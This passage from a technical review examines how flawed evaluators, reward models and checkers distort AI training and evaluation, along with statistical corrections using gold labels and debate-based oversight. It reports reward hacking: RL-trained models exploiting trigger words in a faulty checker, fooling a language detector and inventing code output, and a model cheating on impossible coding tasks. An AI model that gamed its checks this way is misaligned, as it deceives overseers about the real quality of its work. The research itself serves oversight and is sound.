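If half of the answers are good and the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, a long enough search will almost certainly select a good one. With Laplace errors, the chance levels off at 73%. With Student's t errors, it rises at first and then falls back towards 50%, the same as choosing at random. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this result, which holds whenever true quality has an upper and lower limit.

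Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model does not solve the problem. Suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1/t³. A model can then give answers overrated by more than 1,000 points 0.1% of the time, which raises its average score by more than a point but adds only about 0.01 to its divergence from the original model. With standard normal errors, the same change would add about 500. Heavy-tailed errors therefore allow a model to reach any average score while staying close to the original and giving answers that are no better. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty instead raises true quality without limit.

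The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. A 7-billion-parameter reward model gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. This evidence is indirect because they observed scores, not errors, and they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts.

### Noise that depends on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must have caused the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are related to true quality, and they give an example in which such errors cancel the whole gain even though they are unbiased.

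In their example, quality has a standard normal distribution. The evaluator is perfect except on answers within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4. The errors average to zero at every level of quality, so the systematic error b is zero. Yet only one answer in a billion has a quality above 6, while about one in 800 gets a score above 6 through an error. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the answers above it falls to zero, the average of all answers.

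Gui and colleagues proved that when an evaluator's errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on answer quality, a long search ends up choosing answers of the quality at which the spread is largest. If the spread is largest for bad answers, the search can end up choosing worse answers than random selection would. In one of their simulations where this kind of noise lowered the quality of the chosen answers, the evaluator still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

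This complicates the claim that random noise is the lesser threat. Noise that is unbiased at every level of quality can still ruin a search if the evaluator gives each answer one fixed score. But if the noise changes each time an answer is scored, averaging enough scores per answer removes it, as it would in the earlier example.

### How often real reward models fail

Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two programs, and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing from 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as they had two programs to choose from, with losses of 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 points. One of those three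 had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such a fault, because a long search depends only on the highest scores. When a search picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution. In practice, however, a reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs was about as good as a test of the top scores at predicting which combinations would fail. Neither test can rule out a decline in searches longer than those in the data.

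Another experiment fits the explanation about unfamiliar inputs. When a reward model saw mathematics questions together with their answers, accuracy showed no clear decline in searches of up to 256 answers. When it saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and had fallen by 6 points at 256. The clear decline disappeared when Gui and colleagues hid the question but kept the usual chat format, so the missing question was not enough to cause it, and the unfamiliar format probably contributed.

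### Larger panels and more labels

A panel of reward models can reduce overoptimisation if its members err in different places. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such panels beat single reward models, especially when the members' training differed from the first stage onward and not only in the final adjustment on preferences. But the optimised models could still raise their scores without improving, because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. As a panel grows, optimisation converges on the model favoured by the panel's average score, which includes any bias the members share.

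*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* updates the work of Gao and colleagues by examining how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, which were used to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain in gold score was roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the largest possible gain by only about 41%. Optimising further than the labels support adds no gain and risks overoptimisation.

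The law has the same form when the labels contain random Bradley–Terry noise, although the noise can lower the gain by a constant factor. The theory does not include bias shared across labels, so it supports only the part of the claim about random noise, which is that it slows progress without changing its direction.

### Yes/no verdicts

A search with yes/no verdicts has a ceiling that depends on how often the evaluator accepts bad answers. Suppose that a model writes answers until the evaluator accepts one. The accepted answer is good with probability

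r × sensitivity / [r × sensitivity + (1 − r)(1 − specificity)]

where r is the share of all answers that are good. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the accuracy of best-of-K selection from the same quantities. For an evaluator with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and a model that is right 10% of the time, choosing from 10 answers gives an accuracy of 37%. Choosing from any larger number can't raise it above 44%.

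False acceptances matter more than false rejections here. Halving the false acceptances would raise the ceiling to 61%, while eliminating every false rejection would raise it only to 53%. If the errors change each time the evaluator judges an answer, the developer can ask for three verdicts and keep only answers that pass all three, which raises the ceiling to 97% but makes the search take longer. If the errors are fixed, asking three times leaves the ceiling at 44%.

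### Training against a faulty checker

Reinforcement learning can exploit an evaluator's errors more than selection can, because the model can learn to produce whatever the evaluator wrongly accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to an automatic checker for sums with several decimal numbers. With a correct checker, training raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

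| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts at random | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects a common answer format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower, but the model still improves |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
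| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

Systematic rejections did little lasting harm because the models could avoid them. When the checker rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to fool the language detector. Systematic acceptances did more harm because once nearly every answer earned the reward, the models had little left to learn from.

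The trigger words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because they came with different habits. A model could begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but using "python" made it more likely to write code that it could not run and then invent the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already produced the trigger and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average.

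The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. In one test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. Training with the one-sided checker still ended with worse results, apparently because the model learned to err in the direction the checker accepted.

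*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and also concludes that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Systematic errors that a model cannot trigger, such as wrong entries in an answer key, tend to lower accuracy gradually or do limited damage. Random errors mostly slow learning, but they can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited or a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

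Results for random errors may also apply poorly to checkers that are AI models. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that noisy rewards mainly affect how fast a model learns, as long as the rewards remain informative, but it notes that these checkers' errors are neither uniform nor independent.

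## Correcting biased labels with a small set of true ones

Collecting more labels, adding evaluators of the same kind or searching for longer does not remove a shared bias. To remove it, developers need information about the true values, which they can get by collecting gold labels for a small part of the data. They take these labels to equal the true values. The cases with both an ordinary label and a gold one form the validation subsample, which shows how the ordinary labels err. Correction methods depend on different assumptions about those errors, and a wrong assumption can make the corrected estimate worse than the uncorrected one.

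### Rescaling numerical scores

The cautious grader's scores follow S = θ₀ + θ₁Y + u with θ₁ = 0.5, so a gap of 1 point between two groups' average scores stands for a true gap of 2. To correct it, a developer regresses the ordinary labels on the gold ones in the validation subsample, which gives an estimate of θ₁, and then computes

corrected gap = observed gap / estimated θ₁

This works if the grader treats both groups alike and θ₁ is well away from zero. An estimate of θ₁ near zero makes the corrected gap very large, and a negative estimate reverses its sign.

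Nab and colleagues tested the correction on simulated iron supplement trials with 400 patients and a true effect of 6.9. When readings were 25% too high but otherwise tracked the truth closely, the typical error was 2.5 without correction, 1.9 with 15 gold readings and 1.5 with 40. When readings were only 5% too high, the correction never reduced the typical error, even with 50 gold readings. When readings were also very noisy, the typical error was 25 with 50 gold readings and 3 without correction, because a few estimates of θ₁ were close to zero.

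If the errors differ between groups, the developer needs gold labels from each group and a separate θ₀ and θ₁ for each. In the trials where readings were 5% too high in the supplement group only, 50 gold readings cut the typical error from 6.5 to 2.3 when readings were precise. When readings were very noisy, the correction again made the estimates far worse. The correction also adds uncertainty. With precise readings and 50 gold ones, 95% confidence intervals that ignored this uncertainty by treating the estimated θs as exact contained the true effect only 77% of the time.

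### Correcting a pass rate

For yes/no labels, the developer can take the earlier formula for the acceptance rate and solve it for the true share of good answers:

corrected share = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology. The medical test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity gave positive results for 16% of patients. The formula returns (0.16 − 0.10)/0.60, or 10%, which is the true share of patients with the condition.

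The denominator is Youden's J, which equals θ₁ for yes/no labels. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are independent of the truth. Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013), in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, note that this kind of correction is undefined when sensitivity and specificity sum to one, and gives negative counts when they sum to less.

An alternative avoids dividing by J. The developer measures the shares of accepted and rejected answers that are actually good, then applies those shares to the full data. This was the more precise method in simulations by Nouri and colleagues. But the shares depend on how common good answers are. For example, if 44% of a medical test's positive results are correct when 10% of patients have the disease, 70% are correct when 25% have it. Shares measured on one model's answers therefore can't be reused for a better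 model, whereas sensitivity and specificity might stay the same.

False alarms matter most when the thing being counted is rare, as serious safety failures usually are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest makes daily estimates of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the AI labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of all flags are false and the measured share is nearly twice the true one. Missing a tenth of the real violations would lower the measured share by only a tenth. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and, as a rule of thumb, corrects it when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share.

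### Two models and one judge

Suppose models A and B are both right 60% of the time, and the same judge marks both. The judge accepts 90% of each model's correct answers (a sensitivity of 0.9), but it catches a larger share of A's mistakes than of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of right answers | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Share the judge accepts | 58% | 66% |
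| Corrected with a pooled specificity of 0.8 | 54% | 66% |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 60% | 60% |

The raw scores put B ahead by 8 points. A developer who measures the judge's specificity on a mixture of both models' answers gets 0.8, and correcting with that figure widens the false lead to more than 11 points. The pooled correction subtracts the same amount from both scores and then divides both by the same J, here 0.7, so it multiplies a false gap by 1/J and can't close it. With a J of 0.2, an 8-point lead would become 40 points.

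A real judge's J can differ this much between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. On biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. A pooled correction there gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. On mathematics, each judge's values were closer together, at 0.40 and 0.52 for one judge and 0.64 and 0.67 for the other.

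In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in J between models made the pooled correction less accurate than the raw scores. Measuring J separately for each model before pooling would help guard against this, but it requires gold labels for each model, so pooling would save far fewer labels.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not need the judge's error rates at all. It estimates the true average as

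average of all cheap labels + average of (gold label − cheap label) in the validation subsample

Suppose the judge accepts 66% of 10,000 answers from model B. In a random sample of 100 of them, it accepts 66, but only 60 are right according to the gold labels. The judge's rate is 6 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 60%. This correction works even if the judge's errors depend on length, tone, whether the answer is right or anything else, as long as the gold-labeled answers are a random sample of the same 10,000. If the gold-labeled answers come from another model or an easier set of questions, subtracting 6 points may be the wrong adjustment.

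A poor judge can make this estimate noisier than the gold labels alone. A tuned version, called PPI++, guards against that with a weight λ:

average gold label + λ × (average cheap label overall − average cheap label in the subsample)

With λ = 0 this ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is essentially ordinary PPI. The developer chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these methods. The table applies these formulas to models A and B, with 100 gold labels per model and unlimited judge verdicts.

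| Standard error, in percentage points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, own error rates | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| PPI | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| PPI++ | 3.0 | 3.8 |

For model B, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a worse estimate than discarding the judge's verdicts. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes/no labels the tuned version of PPI reaches the best precision possible without further assumptions. With finer-grained scores, tuned PPI can be improved on because the relation between score and true value may be curved. The efficient method then uses the gold labels to estimate the average true value at each score.

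Even the best of these estimates, the tuned one, has a standard error of about 4.9 points for the gap between A and B, assuming the two models' samples are independent. So 200 gold labels are enough to detect a large false lead, but not to tell which model is better when the two are close.

### How many gold labels a weaker judge can save

With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the tuned estimate reduces the number of gold labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no other unbiased method can save more if it treats the judge as a black box and picks the gold cases at random.

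They also proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In weak-to-strong oversight, the judge is normally no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so it can at most halve the number of gold labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

A judge saves fewer gold labels as the model it grades improves, because the model's wrong answers become rarer but the judge's false alarms do not. For example, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 saves 63% of the gold labels for a model that is right 60% of the time, but only 39% for a model that is right 90% of the time. Of 100 answers from the better model, 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and the judge rejects 9 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones.

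A judge can agree with the true labels most of the time and still not reduce the number of true labels needed. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts a random 90% of its answers. The judge's verdicts match the true labels 82% of the time and have no average bias, but they contain no information about which answers are right.

A judge's uncorrected verdicts can rank strong models worse than chance would. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and each of several models gets all of those right plus some others. Whenever a model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the model wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 85% therefore scores 95%, and one with 90% scores 90%. Dorner and colleagues proved that the ranking of such models is always exactly reversed. Real models miss some questions that their judges get right, so the effect is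 weaker in practice. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, judged ten leading models, it got their ranking wrong but did not fully reverse it.

In their experiments, using a model as a judge usually saved less than half of the gold labels, even where the theorem did not apply. On MMLU, savings reached half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 saved less than half when it judged Llama 3 70B, which is also weaker than GPT-4. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot replies, GPT-4 saved nearly half for some models but never reached half. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts increased savings somewhat.

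The limit also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. If an evaluator can check a proof much more reliably than the model can produce one, the saving can be larger. In the more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save up to three quarters of the gold labels.

A method that accepts a little bias can also have lower error than unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, which they restrict to plausible ranges. They calculate those ranges from the gold labels, so the ranges are wide when gold labels are scarce. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, restricting the error rates lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Splitting the cases by the judge's confidence,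 with separate error rates for each group, lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few gold labels.

Fixing the error rates at a single assumed value is riskier. Shen and colleagues proved that if the assumed value is wrong, it causes a bias that more data doesn't remove, while the gain in precision shrinks as the data grows. When 5% of outputs are failures, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed detection rate.

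### Corrections that vary with the answer

Subtracting 6 points from every answer's score corrects the average but leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so a student trained on the shifted scores would still favour long answers. The correction has to vary with length to remove that preference.

Design-based supervised learning does this by giving every case a corrected label, or pseudo-label. It requires a cheap prediction of the true value for every case and a known probability π that the developer picks the case for gold labelling. The pseudo-label is the cheap prediction itself for cases without a gold label. For cases with one, it is

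cheap prediction + (gold label − cheap prediction)/π

Suppose a grader gives an answer worth 6 a score of 8, and the developer checks a random 10% of answers. The pseudo-label is 8 if nobody checks this answer and 8 − 2/0.1 = −12 if somebody does. Its average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−12) = 6, the true value. This holds however inaccurate the grader's score is, so a regression on pseudo-labels has the right coefficients on average. However, the correction adds noise, and the pseudo-label for this answer has a standard deviation of 6.

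In the length example, unlimited biased labels give length a weight of 0.5 when the correct weight is zero. The developer then regresses the error, S − Y, on length in a random subsample of m cases with gold labels. This estimates the bias as 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 1/√m. Subtracting the estimate from the original weight gives a corrected weight that is right on average and has the same standard error. The precision depends only on the number of gold labels, because the error can be measured only in cases that have them. With 100 gold labels, the standard error is about 0.1, whether there are ten thousand biased labels or ten billion.

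With m gold labels, the correction beats the biased weight only when 1/√m is smaller than the bias, so small biases take many gold labels to correct. Correcting a bias of 0.01, for example, helps only with more than 10,000 gold labels. The crossover points are the same as those for cheap labels.

The biased labels may also add little information to the gold labels. Suppose the part of an answer's quality that the observed features don't explain has a standard deviation of 1. A regression on the m gold labels alone then has a standard error of 1/√m, the same as the corrected estimate, so the correction does not improve precision. The best combination of the two estimates has a standard error of 0.71/√m, equivalent to doubling the number of gold labels.

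*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested such corrections on regressions with 6 to 24 coefficients of interest, using three collections of news sentences, online comments and protest reports. Three language models labelled all the texts, and the researchers revealed a few hundred human labels at a time. On the online comments, adding the human corrections directly to the models' yes/no labels gave typical errors of 5.7 to 6.3 percentage points, worse than the 5.2 from the human labels alone. The errors fell to about 4.8 when the researchers first used the human labels to learn how to translate the models' labels.

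On the same comments, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected labels had an error of 3.3 points, lower than any corrected version. Their bias was so small that correcting it with a few hundred human labels added more error through noise than it removed. On the news sentences, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected labels had an error of 12.3 points. The direct correction left it almost unchanged, at 12.4, and the learned one lowered it to 11.5. Keeping the models' probabilities instead of rounding them to a single category made every correction more precise, by 3 to 21% for the direct version and by 0.6 to 4% for the learned one.

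Shaw, He and Shepherd (2018) take a related approach in *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure*. They predict each outcome's error from the other variables and subtract it before fitting the regression. They show that this method can handle systematic or even differential errors if the validation data contain true values. With only a second ordinary measurement, it works only for purely random errors, because a bias would appear in both measurements.

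### When the labels are predictors

Regression calibration is the usual remedy when the flawed measurement is a predictor, as in forecasting code failures from graders' scores. The developer uses the validation subsample to fit a model that predicts the true value from the flawed measurement and the other covariates, then replaces the flawed values with the predicted ones in the main regression. If half of the variance in the scores is random noise, the predicted quality varies half as much as the scores do, so the slope, which the noise had halved, doubles to its true size.

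The method assumes that the error is non-differential, meaning that it is unrelated to the outcome once the true value and the covariates are known. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this assumption fails, from a study of how fat around the internal organs relates to insulin resistance. Measuring this fat takes an MRI scan, so researchers often measure waists instead. In data on 648 people with both measurements, insulin resistance was 27% higher for each standard deviation of fat. Using waist measurements without correction gave 30%, while regression calibration with scans for 40% of the people gave 67%.

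They suspected that waist size also reflects fat under the skin, which has its own link with insulin resistance, so they simulated data in which an unmeasured factor raised both waist size and insulin resistance. The uncorrected estimate was 25% too high. The table shows the bias after each correction, for three ways of choosing whom to scan.

| Method | Random choice | Spread evenly over waist sizes | Largest and smallest waists |
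|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned people only | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Standard regression calibration | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| Weighted average of the two methods above | 42% | 45% | 46% |
| True values where available, predictions elsewhere | 35% | 36% | 36% |

Regression calibration tripled the bias because it removed only one of two opposing errors. Noise in the waist measurements shrank the slope, while the unmeasured factor inflated it. Once the correction had undone the shrinkage, nothing offset the inflation. Discarding everyone who had only a waist measurement and no scan removed the bias completely, as long as the people scanned were chosen at random.

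When the error was non-differential, regression calibration with a random subsample was nearly unbiased in most settings and usually more precise than using the scanned people alone. A developer cannot tell from the error-prone labels alone whether their error is non-differential. Comparing the corrected estimate with an estimate from the gold labels alone is a useful check, but with few gold labels it will reveal only a large discrepancy.

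### Choosing which cases to check

Checking the answers that the judge scored highest is a poor way to estimate its bias, even though training will reinforce those answers, because high scores partly reflect errors in the answers' favor. In the earlier example with one noisy judge and 100 answers, the judge overrated the winner by 1.77 points on average, although its errors averaged zero over all answers. Subtracting 1.77 from every score would create a bias where there was none.

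A developer can safely check a non-random sample if it knows each case's probability of selection, keeps that probability above zero and weights the results accordingly. Dobi and colleagues sample more heavily from widely viewed and risky content, then reweight. They estimate the labeller's error rates on cases drawn in the same way, because a convenient set of test cases may be easier to label than the content people mostly see. Checking only the people with the largest and smallest waists gives those in the middle no chance of selection, so no weighting can represent them.

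Gold labels can also come from outside the study. Nab and colleagues distinguish internal validation studies, which measure the truth for some of the study's own cases, from external ones, which use other cases. External gold labels may already exist and cost nothing, but correcting with them assumes that the errors are the same in both places. This assumption failed in the earnings reports, even within a single company from one year to another.

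When the budget covers several tasks, the best split depends on how much uncertainty the judge leaves in each. Under a classical rule from survey sampling, the number of gold labels for a task should be proportional to

√(importance × remaining variance / cost per label)

where the remaining variance is what is left after the best use of the cheap labels. If two equally important tasks have remaining variances of 0.24 and 0.024, the harder one should get about three times as many labels. This split achieves the same total error as an equal one with about a fifth fewer labels.

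The remaining variances are unknown at the start. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, estimate them as the gold labels arrive and collect each new label where it seems likely to reduce error most. Compared with an equal split, their method reached the same accuracy with up to 22.7% fewer labels in simulations, but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 questions. The gains were larger in constructed scenarios where the questions also differed in importance or cost.

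*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) applied both correction and selective checking to the descriptions of $126 billion in grants to American universities. Eight sets of AI-based predictions put the amount given for research at between $12.5 billion and $15 billion. After correction with the same 651 human-labelled descriptions, all eight agreed to within $0.4 billion. With 100 labels, checking the descriptions where a mistake was likely and a lot of money was at stake gave 42% less error than choosing descriptions in proportion to the money alone. When the predictions were poorly calibrated, and so a poor guide to where mistakes were likely, selective checking did worse than the simpler rule. The choice of human reader mattered more than the choice of model, since replacing one reader's labels with another's could move the total by $3.9 billion.

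### From averages to training

Most of these results concern an average, such as the share of a finished model's answers that are right. This is true of Rogan–Gladen, the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, and the work on pooled error rates, efficient estimators and bounded error rates. A developer can use these results to estimate how well a model performs or to compare two models, but they do not produce better training labels.

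In principle, pseudo-labels can also be used to train a student. Their average for any kind of answer is the true average quality, so a student that minimises squared error on enough of them converges to E[Y|X] instead of E[S|X]. The same applies to a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry loss is linear in the label. Ye and colleagues also extend their allocation rule from averages to regression and choice models, which include Bradley–Terry.

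The corrected labels are noisy, which can make training difficult. If the developer checks 10% of pairs and the judge preferred the wrong answer in a checked pair, that pair's pseudo-label is 10, even though the only possible verdicts are 0 and 1. With a label above 1, the Bradley–Terry loss has no lower limit, and a flexible reward model can keep reducing it by widening the gap between its scores for the two answers in that pair. A student trained with squared error could memorise the score of −12 in the earlier example. Regressions with a few coefficients average out such values, but a large network may not.

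The number of gold labels needed also grows with the number of student weights to be corrected. In the length example, correcting p weights separately with m gold labels adds about p/m to the average squared error, so correcting 1,000 weights takes about 4,000 gold labels before it helps. A developer who already suspects length can correct that one weight with a handful. Fitting a simple model of the judge's errors, using a few suspected features such as length and tone, and subtracting its predictions from the judge's labels before training therefore takes far fewer gold labels. This removes only the biases that someone thought to include. Gold labels can also be used to choose between a few candidate supervisors. The number needed for this, which Li and Cai bounded, does not grow with the size of the student.

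Training also changes the answers the judge marks, so old gold labels go out of date. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted 30% of wrong programs before RLHF and 48% afterwards. Suppose half of a model's programs are right, both before and after training, and evaluators always accept 90% of the right ones. The acceptance rate then rises from 60% to 69%. A developer who corrects both figures with the specificity measured before training would get 50% and 65%, and report a 15-point gain when there was none. As with models A and B, the models before and after training each need their own gold labels.

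## Oversight when no one can supply the true labels

Corrections such as prediction-powered inference treat the gold label as the truth. When a model's work is too hard for anyone to check reliably, the best available reference is another judgement, perhaps from a group of experts or a stronger model, and it also contains errors. The effect of a correction then depends on whether those errors resemble the judge's.

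### What an imperfect reference does

Suppose 100 answers are good and 100 are bad. A judge and the reference both accept all the good answers, but the judge also accepts 30 of the bad ones and the reference accepts 20. A developer who takes the reference as the truth will measure the judge's accuracy as follows.

| | True value | Measured, if the judge and reference err independently | Measured, if the judge also accepts the reference's 20 |
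|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Specificity | 70% | 70% | 87.5% |

A judge looks more accurate than it is if it shares the reference's mistakes, and less accurate if it makes different ones. In both cases, correcting the judge's 65% acceptance rate with the error rates measured against the reference gives 60%, the share of answers the reference accepts. Only 50% of the answers are good, so the correction replaces the judge's bias with the reference's.

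Random noise in a numerical reference does little harm to an estimated average, but it does more harm to an estimate of how much error a panel of judges shares. If judge j's score is Y + eⱼ and the reference is Y + η, the judge's measured error is eⱼ − η, so every judge's measured error contains the same η. Afrin and Shihab proved that independent noise with variance τ² therefore adds τ² to the covariance between any two judges' measured errors, exactly as a shared error would. The noise doesn't change how much the judges disagree with each other.

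Nine judges with independent errors of variance 1 count as nine independent votes. If their errors were measured against a reference whose noise has variance 0.5, they would appear to have a correlation of 0.33, and the panel would seem to count as only about 2.5 independent votes.

A second reference can remove this artefact. The developer measures one judge's errors against reference 1 and another judge's against reference 2, then calculates the covariance between the two sets:

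cov(eⱼ − η₁, eₖ − η₂) = cov(eⱼ, eₖ) − cov(eⱼ, η₂) − cov(η₁, eₖ) + cov(η₁, η₂)

If the references' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the last three terms are zero and only the true covariance remains. Otherwise the result can be too high or too low. In the next table, the judges share an error with variance 0.5, and each reference has its own random noise with variance 0.2.

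| Other errors in both references | Apparent shared variance, one reference | Apparent shared variance, two references |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| An error of variance 0.3 that the judges do not make | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The judges' shared error at half size | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| The judges' shared error at full size | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row is the dangerous case for oversight, because when both references share the judges' error, the error is completely hidden. Such references are in effect two more members of the panel, so the earlier proof that a panel's own scores can't reveal its shared error applies to them too.

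Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the references work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge. They confirmed the method only in simulations, where the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 however noisy the references were. Their results with real references are a reason for caution, because the reward models they used were negatively correlated on open-ended prompts. Two measures that each equal true quality plus unrelated noise should be positively correlated.

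Even with good references, the method would need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used it to calculate a guaranteed limit on the harm from searching for high-scoring answers. They tested it on school mathematics, where one reference was an exact answer key. With 80 pairs of answers, the margin for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical variance they wanted to estimate was 0.017. They would have needed roughly 100,000 pairs to get a useful limit.

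### When experts are the reference

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of correct and flawed solutions that specialists checked. Its medical dataset shows how uncertain an expert reference can be. It contains 319 multiple-choice questions, each answered by GPT-4 and then by two clinicians. The clinicians could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Each agreed with the official answer key on only 51% to 59% of their questions. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer.

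The questions were unusually hard because the researchers had chosen them so that GPT-4 disagreed with the answer key on 80% of them. Choosing questions this way probably also includes more questions with wrong answers in the key. Some disagreements may reflect differences between British and American medical practice. Recchia and colleagues therefore marked the 97 questions as unreliable instead of deciding which answers were right.

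The clinicians' errors may also have depended on the model's, because they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning before giving their own answers. The one clinician who answered every question agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the first 149. The researchers then told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. On the remaining 170, this clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 58%, while their agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians hardly changed. The warning may not have caused the whole shift, since the two sets of questions were different, but when people read a model's reasoning before supplying reference labels, we can't assume their errors are independent of the model's.

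### From easy cases to hard ones

Another option is to measure a judge's error rates on tasks with known answers and apply them to the rest. Suppose people can check 80% of a model's answers, and the judge is wrong on 5% of those. Its overall error rate could then be anywhere from 4% (if it is always right about the other 20%) to 24% (if it is always wrong about them). Checking more of the easy answers makes the 5% more precise but leaves the range just as wide.

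The rates are likely to differ for two reasons. Answers are often checkable because the evaluators' usual methods work on them, so the judge is likely to do best on those answers. Uncheckable answers may also be wrong in different ways. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. A judge's record at catching ordinary bugs is weak evidence of how often it catches code written to get past the tests.

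Bowkis and colleagues argue that direct feedback better explains models' success at writing, since people can judge writing fairly well. They are responding to a common hope that training models on enough checkable tasks will also make them good at uncheckable ones, with writing as an apparent example. They are mainly concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers could instead train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but if those tests don't measure honesty, the model can become excellent at predicting their results without getting any better at designing the experiment.

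They see two ways to justify the step from easy tasks to hard ones. One is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will carry over. The other is a better method of judging the hard task itself, which is the aim of scalable oversight.

### A debate rule for systematic errors

Debate is a scalable oversight method in which two AI systems argue for and against a claim before a human judge. The judge examines only the steps on which the debaters disagree. Theoretical versions usually assume that people judge these steps correctly, or at least that sampling can average out their mistakes.

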